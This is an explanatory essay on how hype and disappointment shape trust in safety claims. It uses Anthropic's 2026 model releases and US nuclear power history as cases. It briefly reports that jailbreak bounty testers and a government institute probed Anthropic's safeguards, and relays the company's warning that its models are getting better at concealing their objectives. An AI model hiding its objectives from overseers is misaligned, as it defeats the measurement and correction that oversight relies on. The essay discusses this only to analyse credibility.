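# How hype and disappointment cycles shape trust in AI safety claims

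## Hype cycles and what it means to trust a safety claim

A hype cycle is a proposed pattern in which expectations of a new technology climb well past the evidence, collapse when early products disappoint, and then partly recover. Meanwhile, developers, officials and critics make claims about how dangerous the technology is, and everyone else has to decide which to believe. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case because the companies that build the most capable systems both vouch for them and warn about them.

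On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, describing it as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, and Mythos is Anthropic's name for its most capable class. Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that Mythos-class models "present significant risks", mainly because they are very good at breaking into computer systems and increasingly good at biology. It justified the release by pointing to classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and hand them to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and had let only a handful of organisations use a model of this class.

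The larger warning came on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. That sentence relays a concern rather than making a forecast, and it does not name Fable 5. Anthropic was more specific about its own models, writing that the most capable had already shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, that its safeguards were incomplete, and that people had bypassed them before. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company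 also said its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline", because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives. Two weeks later, Anthropic released a successor model, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again gave the company's safeguards as the reason it could offer the model to everyone.

The assurance and the warning are literally compatible, because the assurance covers one model in 2026 with its classifiers running, while the warning about humanity covers more advanced systems, and only if nobody builds adequate protection around them. But a member of the public who hears both has to form a single opinion of the company, and even close readers of the prospectus disagreed about how it presented the risks. Nolan, a reporter at Fortune, thought its risk disclosures, which took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, were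 perhaps the wildest that any company going public had ever made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

Here, hype means public claims about a technology's future, good or bad, that go beyond the evidence for them. A forecast that AI will cure most diseases by a given year and a forecast that it will kill everyone by a given year both count if the speaker has too little evidence to support the date. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence at the time, not on whether it later comes true. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) instead counts as AI hype any claim about performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory. That definition also covers descriptions of present systems, such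 as saying that a model understands language when it has scored well on a multiple-choice test. It is very strict about forecasts, since nobody can run an experiment on a system that does not exist yet.

A safety claim is any statement about how dangerous a technology is or what someone is doing about it. An assurance is a statement that a system is safe enough, like the one Anthropic made for Fable 5 in June. A safety promise is a commitment to take a stated precaution, such as testing before release or pausing at some threshold. Anthropic had made a soft one in April 2026, when it said it hoped to give all its users Mythos-level abilities if it first built safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. A warning is a statement that a system is or will be dangerous.

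People find out in different ways whether they were right to believe these claims. One disaster can refute an assurance, but years without one support it only slowly. An assurance is also easier to test if it is definite enough to be wrong. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of Fable 5's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, to describe the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" instead of "low". It is hard to say what event would show that either description was wrong. A safety promise concerns the speaker's own conduct, so outsiders can check it if they can see that conduct and the wording is firm. Warnings are the hardest to judge, because when the harm does not occur, the warning may have been wrong or early, or people may have heeded it.

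### How expectations turn into obligations

The sociology of expectations, a branch of the social study of science and technology, offers an explanation for why claims so often go beyond the evidence. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, relay Alkemade and Suurs's argument that beliefs about a technology's future performance drive early decisions more than its current performance does, because few instruments and indicators exist at that stage. An investor considering a product five years away has to rely on a description of it, and that description has effects long before anyone can check it.

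The innovation scholar Harro van Lente identifies three such effects. Expectations lend a project legitimacy, which gives it some shelter from early criticism. They give direction, because engineers who believe in a particular future know what to work on next. And they let people who have never met coordinate, since a chip maker, a funder and a university department can all prepare for the same thing. In 1993 van Lente described how expectations then harden into obligations, through what he called promise-requirement cycles:

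1. Someone promises, in general terms, what a technology will do, and the promise attracts interest.
2. Users, funders and regulators translate the promise into specific requirements.
3. They compare progress with those requirements as milestones come due.
4. The promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise in light of the results, and the cycle begins again from the revised version.

A shortfall at the third step does not necessarily end support, because supporters tolerate some gap between promise and performance. A success makes promises in the next round more credible.

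The release of Fable 5 can serve as an example in which the promise concerns safety. In April, Anthropic promised Mythos-level abilities for everyone once the safeguards were good enough. The requirement was a set of classifiers that could withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. As a milestone, Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for a bounty had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one trick that works on a wide range of requests. The revision came at launch, when Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and costly instead. These steps match van Lente's fairly well, but the roles differ. In his account, other people turn the promise into requirements, whereas Anthropic wrote the condition itself and then judged that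 it had met it, though outside testers took part.

Broader expectations can survive more disappointment. Ruef and Markard (2010) distinguished specific expectations about a single project, which are volatile, from general expectations about a whole field, which last longer, and from shared ideas about a technology's role in society, which tend to last longest. Anthropic has made statements of all three kinds. Its claim that the classifiers would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions was specific, and users could have found it wrong within a week. Its claim that safeguards can keep up with AI's abilities is about the whole field. According to ABC News, the company also predicted in its prospectus that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, which no single bad product could refute. Trust in safety claims could presumably fall at one level and not another,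 so a person might stop believing one company's assurances but still expect somebody to make AI safe.

Logue and Grimes (2022) described hype as a resource in the short term and a risk in the long term. It brings in money and attention, but the audience later holds promoters to their claims, and bigger claims give them more to deliver. Promoters who fall short try to repair the damage by producing new evidence, adjusting the goal, or presenting the failure as a step towards it. If the repair fails, supporters withdraw their money and leave the field. Safety assurances plausibly work the same way. A developer who says "safe" without qualification will probably win customers or permission sooner than one who says "safe against the attacks we have tried", but stands to lose more trust when an attack succeeds.

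Bakker and Budde (2012) distinguish enactors, who build a technology and promote a particular future for it, from selectors, who choose which of the competing futures deserve money, business or endorsement. Investors, buyers and industry analysts are selectors. Regulators are too, because they decide whose assurance is good enough for approval and whose warning justifies a rule. Developers have to address several groups of selectors at once, which partly explains why Anthropic's two documents differ. The June announcement was for customers, who wanted to know whether they could use the model, while the October prospectus was for investors, who can sue if a company leaves out a serious danger it knew about.

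Selectors are in a weak position to judge enactors because enactors supply much of their information. Thais argues that exaggerated claims shift the work of checking onto consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the equipment or access to do it. Funders want novelty and quick returns, so researchers and developers have reason to overstate the speed and originality of their work and say less about its safety and reliability. Thais writes that when selectors then overestimate a system's abilities, the public may be exposed to harmful technology and governments may adopt misguided policy.

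### Gartner's curve

The best-known model of hype and disappointment is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995 to show how expectations change over time. They shoot up to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb a gentler "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". People had long complained about hype, but they mostly treated it as noise. Fenn described it as a sequence of stages and, more importantly, included a recovery after the disappointment.

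She meant the chart mainly as a warning to buyers, who tended to buy unproven products at the peak. She also thought that moving too late could be the more serious mistake, and over the years the chart became a tool for deciding when to adopt a technology. Gartner encouraged its clients to classify themselves as aggressive, moderate or conservative adopters and to time their adoption accordingly. A technology in the trough could now look like a bargain. Shi and Herniman put Gartner's clientele at more than 10,000 companies, including most of the Global 500, so the chart reaches a good share of the people who buy technology for large firms.

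It is much less clear whether technologies actually follow the curve. Shi and Herniman found little academic work on the question, and most of what they found set out to confirm that hype cycles exist, using counts of patents, news coverage or searches. Some of these studies find the pattern. Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and saw signs of a hype cycle in all three biofuel technologies they followed. But three cases can't show how many technologies rise without falling, or fall and never recover. Finding that out would require choosing a sample of technologies before knowing how they turned out.

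The curve's vertical axis is also used inconsistently. Steinert and Leifer pointed out that researchers sometimes use it to measure expectations and sometimes visibility, a criticism that Shi and Herniman take up. The two can diverge, most sharply over safety. A fatal accident makes a technology extremely visible but lowers expectations of it, so a researcher who counted newspaper stories would record the accident as a peak. Instead of keeping a separate curve for expectations, Dedehayir and Steinert would look for bursts of hype within the older models of how technologies spread, which plot the number of adopters over time.

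*Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, states that decision makers often act as if hype cycles were real, while the evidence "remains mixed". It describes a simulation in which expectations respond to a technology's performance, media attention amplifies them, adoption affects how much firms reinvest, and reinvestment improves the technology. Early runs produce an overshoot, a slowdown in adoption after performance disappoints, and a recovery as the technology improves. The depth and timing of the slump depend heavily on how strongly the media react, how slowly people adjust their expectations, and how fast engineers learn. The pattern therefore has at least one plausible mechanism, but the modellers have yet to fit the simulation to data from an industry, and because the results are so sensitive to its settings, other settings might well produce other patterns.

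Belief in the curve may also help to create it. If enough buyers hold off until the trough, they deepen it, and their later purchases produce the recovery. Promoters can also use a chart that shows disappointment as temporary, since anyone with a failed product can say that it has reached the trough.

Fenn's curve tracks hopes for a technology's usefulness, not its danger. The curve is already a shaky conjecture, and assuming that trust in safety claims rises and falls with it adds a second. Whether AI since 2022 fits the curve is also an open question. A better starting point is to ask what makes a speaker believable.

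### Credibility, and what disappointment should do to it

Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker. It depends on whether the audience thinks the speaker is competent to know and honest about what they know. After a missed forecast, listeners who think a company sincerely expected its product to work will doubt its competence, and those who think it knew better will doubt its honesty. Doubts about honesty spread to more of the company's claims, because a sincere but poor forecaster may still report her test results reliably, whereas a dishonest one is unreliable about anything that affects her interests.

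If a company promises that its AI will do an accountant's whole job by the end of the year and it can't, whether a danger is now less pressing depends on what that danger requires. Some warnings concern abilities that no system has yet, and if progress is slower than promised, those dangers are probably further off. Other warnings concern abilities that testers have already observed, and a model's failure at accounting doesn't make it any worse at writing malicious software. A system can also do harm because people rely on it when it isn't good enough. Thais points to systems for sorting patients by urgency, allocating welfare benefits or choosing whom to lay off, and notes that for many such applications the claimed performance is unproven or doesn't hold up in real use.

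Anthropic's prospectus describes both future and present dangers. Its concern about "sufficiently advanced" systems depends on abilities that AI does not yet have, so a reader who has lost faith in the company's forecasts has some reason to discount it, or at least to expect the danger later. The prospectus also states that the company's best models have already shown abilities useful to weapon makers, which is not a forecast.

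Listeners may still discount both the promises and the warnings. The same executives often make both, sometimes in one interview, and a listener who can check neither has only the speaker's record to go on. Discounting both can be reasonable. If a promise and a warning both assume, say, that AI will soon do all the work of AI researchers, then both become weaker when that assumption fails. But it is a mistake to extend the discount to warnings that have evidence of their own. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake, trusting a company's assurances too much because its product works very well. How often real audiences make either mistake is an empirical question.

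Audiences also have to consider whether a speaker gains from being believed. Anthropic gains when people believe its assurances about a model, because it sells the model. It also gains from safety promises. Its Form S-1 gives its public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so a reputation for care is part of what it offers investors. Even warnings can benefit a company, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and presents them as dangers. A speaker who gains from a statement may still be telling the truth, but is more likely to have said the same thing even if it were false.

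### How far a statement should move a listener

The likelihood ratio of a statement is how much more likely someone is to make it if it is true than if it is false. To update their belief that the statement is true, a listener expresses that belief as odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

In this invented example, a listener is 70% sure that a new model is safe. She thinks the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it is not, because the company would profit from the release and may not have noticed the fault. Of 1,000 such models, 700 would be safe and 300 unsafe. The company would vouch for 665 of the safe models and 240 of the unsafe ones, so about 73% of the 905 models it vouches for would be safe. The company's claim should therefore raise her confidence only slightly, from 70% to about 73%.

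Now suppose an outside laboratory has a test that 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass. In the same population, 665 safe models and 60 unsafe ones would pass, so a pass should raise her confidence that a model is safe to about 92%. The company and the laboratory differ only in how often they approve unsafe models.

| What the listener learns | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | Belief that it is safe (70% before) |
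|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says it is safe | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 73% |
| Company does not say so | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 37% |
| Model passes the outside test | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 92% |
| Model fails the outside test | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 13% |

The listener expects the company to say "safe", so its silence would change her belief far more than its claim does. This kind of imbalance may partly explain what researchers call trust asymmetry, the finding that bad news lowers trust more than good news of similar size raises it. Repeating the claim in an advertisement, an interview and a parliamentary hearing does not help the company either, because the listener already knows what it wants to say. A second outside test with the same error rates would raise her confidence from 92% to about 98%, provided that it does not miss the same faults as the first.

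A boom can plausibly make the company's assurance even weaker evidence. If more money depends on the release, and the company would now vouch for an unsafe model 90% of the time, its assurance raises her belief only to about 71%. At 95% the ratio is 1, and the assurance doesn't change her belief at all, even when it is true. A careful company's assurances also become weaker evidence if listeners can't tell it apart from its competitors.

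Warnings can be treated the same way. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus along with near ones, so including a risk is weak evidence. Extinction appears much less often than competition or regulation, which should count for something. But as Nolan notes, Anthropic has talked about such risks consistently, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anyone who knew the company would have expected the extinction warning. Its admission that it may become worse at measuring its own models' behaviour is probably more informative, since a company that sells itself on safety has little to gain by inventing that.

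In practice, listeners don't know a test's error rates. The outside test is convincing almost entirely because of the assumption that only 20% of unsafe models pass, and real tests vary a great deal on this. The bounty hunters who attacked Fable 5's safeguards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first session. The bounty's clean result alone therefore deserved less weight than the hours suggest. Outside testing also requires access to the system. Thais cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition, and credits it with pushing the companies involved to make their systems safer. Those products were already on the market, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

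## Nuclear power from 1954: how safety assurances lost credibility

Nuclear power was widely popular in the United States in the 1950s, but by the late 1980s most Americans opposed it. The decline in support is unusually easy to follow because historians have read the files behind the official safety assurances, and pollsters were already asking about nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident.

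The promises began within months of the bombing of Hiroshima. In December 1945 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power could "cure as well as kill", and Newsweek passed on ideas that included atomic cars and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep people cool in summer. Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute that decision more to the Cold War than to any shortage of electricity. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build useful power plants first, and they wanted to show that the atom had a peaceful side. (Both authors worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that now oversees American reactors.)

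The most famous promise came the same year from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), who told a meeting of science writers to expect electricity "too cheap to meter" in their children's homes. Defenders of the industry later argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms and was the subject of a secret AEC programme, and not fission, which splits heavy atoms and powers every commercial reactor. Wellock went through Strauss's papers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence for this. The suggestions Strauss's staff made for the speech all concerned fission. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he said it might be close at hand and that he hoped to live to see it. A year later he described fusion power as very distant.

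So the promise was about fission, and it was hype. But Strauss had told his audience he was speaking for himself, and people in the industry disowned the remark. The president of a Cleveland utility called it "a myth", since fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. Critics quoted the phrase for decades, and it clearly embarrassed the industry, but it's hard to show that it reduced public trust. The AEC's handling of safety probably damaged trust more.

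### One agency with two jobs

Congress made the AEC responsible for building nuclear weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth. But the AEC's claims about safety were more careful than Strauss's about price. It never said that accidents were impossible. The chairman of its panel of outside reactor experts told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". That was candid, but it required the public to trust the people making the judgment.

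The same panel soon reviewed a plan by a group of utilities to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about this type than about water-cooled reactors, and the panel reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Strauss then let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The AEC refused to show Michigan's governor the panel's report and offered Congress's oversight committee a copy only if the committee kept it secret. In August 1956 the commissioners issued the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". One of the majority explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay "a very important program".

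After this, outsiders could not tell whether an assurance from the AEC reflected what its own experts thought, even though the commissioners may well have been right that later tests would settle the open questions.

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but manufacturers and utilities wanted the government to add to it. In 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that without government cover his company would stop work on a plant already under construction. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million. A company can sincerely believe that a disaster is very unlikely and still refuse to risk bankruptcy over it. But listeners could learn more from a manufacturer's refusal to proceed without government insurance than from its assurances, which it was about as likely to give if its reactors were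 unsafe as if they were safe.

While considering that law, Congress asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's 1957 report, WASH-740, estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if all the main safety systems failed. The AEC polled experts on the probability and called it "exceedingly low", about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the AEC's attempt to update the report in 1965. Reactors had grown, so the worst case was now perhaps 45,000 deaths. One contractor, with little operating data, could only say that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. A second estimate was so optimistic that the AEC's own staff considered it useless. The AEC published none of the updated findings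 until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

By then the AEC had lost several public arguments. In 1970 it announced a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine without having thoroughly studied the geology. Kansas's state geologist and others objected, and they turned out to be right. In 1971, after small-scale tests of emergency cooling went badly, the AEC rushed out interim rules for the systems meant to flood a reactor's core with water if normal cooling fails. Walker and Wellock think it should have admitted the problem's potential importance and taken time to study it. Instead it hurried to protect public confidence, which also concerned British officials later, during the BSE cattle disease outbreak. The hearings that followed the interim rules ran for 135 days, and some of the AEC's own experts disagreed in public about the rules.

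The AEC sometimes failed to gain trust even when it had a good case. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a laboratory it funded, calculated that its radiation limits would allow 17,000 extra cancers a year, and later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought these figures were far too high, because Gofman and Tamplin had assumed that everyone in the country would receive the dose permitted at a plant's fence. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases to about a hundredth of the old level, but many critics said they doubted it would enforce the new limit. A student who heard a government radiation expert debate a critic of the AEC said that the expert "sounds good, but we can't believe him", because he worked for the government.

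Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and split its dual role of promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety between two new agencies. Safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Critics had compared the AEC's dual role to a fox guarding a henhouse, though President Nixon had also wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo.

### What the Reactor Safety Study calculated

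The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited a large, nearly finished study of accident risk. The AEC had commissioned it in 1972 from a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the AEC's general manager hoped it would "bury" WASH-740. But Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took about 60 people three years, and the NRC published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400.

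No reactor of this type had ever melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller failures. They drew an event tree for each possible starting event, such as a burst pipe, with branches for whether each safety system works or fails. They also drew a fault tree for each safety system, which traces its failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes with known or estimated failure rates. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the probability of that accident. In an invented example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the core melts this way once in 100,000 years.

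Multiplying the failure probabilities of two safety systems gives the chance that both fail only if the second probability assumes the first system has already failed. A single cause that disables several systems at once can make an accident far more likely than their separate failure rates suggest. In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on the plant's electrical cables. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

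The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that they expected to be running by about 1980. They thought that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. To estimate the rare bad ones, they combined different releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, 140,000 combinations in all. An executive summary set the results beside more familiar dangers:

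| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

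The summary also put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work", and the agency announced in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

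These comparisons had serious weaknesses. The figures for fires and air crashes came largely from records, while those for reactors came from a model. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five either way, which was small for a first attempt at such a calculation. The death counts also covered only people who would die soon after the accident. The team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 extra cancers a year, at a rate that would decline over a few decades. The comparisons therefore left out most of its victims. The summary disclosed both the restriction and the cancers, adding that the cancers would be hard to detect among 17,000 cases a year from other causes, but the ratio of 10,000 to 1 was much easier to quote.

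Wellock traces the comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations. The comparisons also distracted attention from the study's most surprising result. Nuclear officials had long assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million per reactor per year, but Rasmussen's estimate was 50 times higher. The team also found that much of the danger came from small leaks and human error, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe.

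### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

Congressman Morris Udall, whose committee oversaw the NRC, thought people were claiming more from the study than it supported, including in the debate over renewing the Price-Anderson Act. At his urging, the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a range of views on nuclear safety, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study a conscientious and honest effort. They judged event trees and fault trees sound and thought the NRC should use them more widely. They also considered the study the most complete single account of reactor accident probabilities. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely.

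The reviewers could not say whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated failures with a common cause, but it also had not accounted for operators improvising to prevent an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were certain that the error bands were too narrow, because the data were thin and some of the statistics were plainly wrong. They also found the report so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly. They called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents" that understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty, and Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a rebuttal that drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argued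 that the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the reviewers' findings, withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist, sent this statement to the agency's licensing judges with a survey of how NRC staff had used the study. The staff had mentioned the study often, but only three pieces of their work relied on it enough to need reconsideration. Most of their letters about the study did not explain how uncertain its results were. The study had therefore done more to support the NRC's public assurances than its engineering decisions.

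Speakers on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast that month, disagreed about what the withdrawal meant. Henry Kendall, a founder of the critical Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the industry's claim to have proven reactors safe was now "demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, denied that the NRC had really withdrawn its endorsement. Udall was pleased because he thought the agency was starting to behave like a referee. Harold Lewis said that reactors were not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that everyone should be less sure how safe they were. Lewis's reading seems the most accurate, but it is also the hardest to convey in a few words.

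### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its reactors. The emergency cooling started as designed, but unclear instruments misled the operators. They did not realise the reactor was losing water and turned the emergency cooling down to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made much worse by human error, the kind of accident that WASH-1400 had ranked as important and that regulators had neglected. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) research and rules did not reflect that finding. Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and Wellock, in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the accident with saving the method. The consequences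 were mild, as WASH-1400 had predicted for most core melts. The containment building held, very little radioactivity escaped, and two decades of health studies found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

The accident is some evidence that the study's published rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too low, though one accident can't settle what the true rate was. American reactors of this type had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at the published rate the chance of a melt was about 2%. If the true rate was five times higher, at the top of the study's range, the chance was about 10%.

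The accident did much more harm to the official assurance. The AEC and NRC had never called a severe accident impossible, but they had treated it as almost incredible. Two months before the accident, Taylor had told television viewers that backup systems went to a fifth level. During the crisis, officials and company experts contradicted each other about the danger. The NRC's chairman worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and newspapers repeated the possibility in headlines. His agency then determined that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

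### What the polls recorded

Support for nuclear power had been slipping before the accident. In Harris polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s, but by October 1978 the ratio was two to one. That month Harris also found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed having a plant in their own community. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than 40 polls taken in the nine months or so after the accident. Supporters of building more plants had led by 26 percentage points before it. Their lead fell to 1 point just afterwards and recovered to 19 by August 1979. It disappeared in autumn, around the time that a presidential commission reported on the accident, and stood at 12 in January 1980, by which time opposition had grown by 7 points overall.

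The share of Americans who called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe hardly changed, from 64% in October 1978 to 67% a week after the Three Mile Island accident, though the share saying "very safe" fell by 5 points. But majorities in several polls accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger. People could apparently think the company had lied to them and still believe engineers could make reactors safe.

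Opposition to new plants also varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance about safety the poll question contained, so a single figure for "support" means little unless pollsters repeat the same question.

The larger and more lasting shift in public opinion came after a reactor of a very different design exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986. A poll the next month found that 78% of Americans opposed building more plants. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa (2001) tracked poll questions from the 1970s to 1999 and concluded that Three Mile Island had made the public ambivalent, while Chernobyl produced a solid majority against new plants. In March 1999, 60% opposed new plants and 26% favored them.

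Rosa lists the industry's misstatements about safety, cost and waste among the causes of this distrust, along with the accidents themselves and a growing mistrust of institutions. The polls don't show how much each contributed. Radioactive fallout from weapons tests had frightened people since the late 1950s, and the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally. Cost also mattered, at least to utilities, which ordered no new American plants after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, cost about $39 million. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990, cost over $6 billion, about 23 times as much per unit of capacity before adjusting for inflation. Public distrust contributed to Seabrook's cost through years of lawsuits and protests, so the effects of distrust and cost are even harder to separate. The effect of the assurances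 alone can't be measured, because there is no comparison case with the same accidents and costs but a franker AEC.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC tightened regulation to address what had gone wrong. It paused new operating licences, set stricter requirements for training operators, and stationed at least two inspectors at each plant. It also began to study small leaks and systematically collect reports of minor faults, having belatedly realised that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants but nobody had shared the information. The NRC also required an evacuation plan for everyone within 10 miles of a plant. New York State refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to operate it.

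None of this restored the trust that the AEC had enjoyed in the 1950s. In 1990, 15 years after the government separated nuclear regulation from promotion, the NRC proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose no individual to more than 1 millirem of radiation a year. That was a hundredth of the limit it was adopting for the general public. People at public meetings demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, and the agency shelved the plan.

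### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, attributed such conflicts more to distrust than to public ignorance. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which 103 college students imagined a large nuclear plant in their community. They read 45 hypothetical news items about its management and rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust. The bad news had much larger effects than the good. A year without reported safety problems, for example, did little for trust. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal power to shut the plant down.

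Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He argued that bad events are visible and definite while good ones are often just the absence of an accident, that people find sources of bad news more believable, and that distrust perpetuates itself because people avoid the contact that might correct it. His result is suggestive, but it rests on students' guesses about their own reactions rather than on actual changes in trust, and it's unclear how to match good and bad events for size. Some of the asymmetry may also be sensible inference rather than bias, since even most badly run plants get through a year without an accident, which makes an accident-free year weak evidence of safety.

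How people react to news about an industry also depends on how much they already trust it. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry, measuring people's general trust in the industry and their reactions to news about it. Good and bad news had different effects, as Slovic would expect, but people who already distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after either kind. In the nuclear survey, they also rated the good news as less positive and found bad news more informative than good. This fits critics' response to the AEC's cut in radiation limits, which they took as another promise the agency would not keep.

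Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news affected trust more than good news overall. But British opinion leaned against such food, so the overall result could have come from the many opponents accepting bad news and dismissing good news. When they grouped people by existing attitude, those with clear views in either direction mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news on people in the middle.

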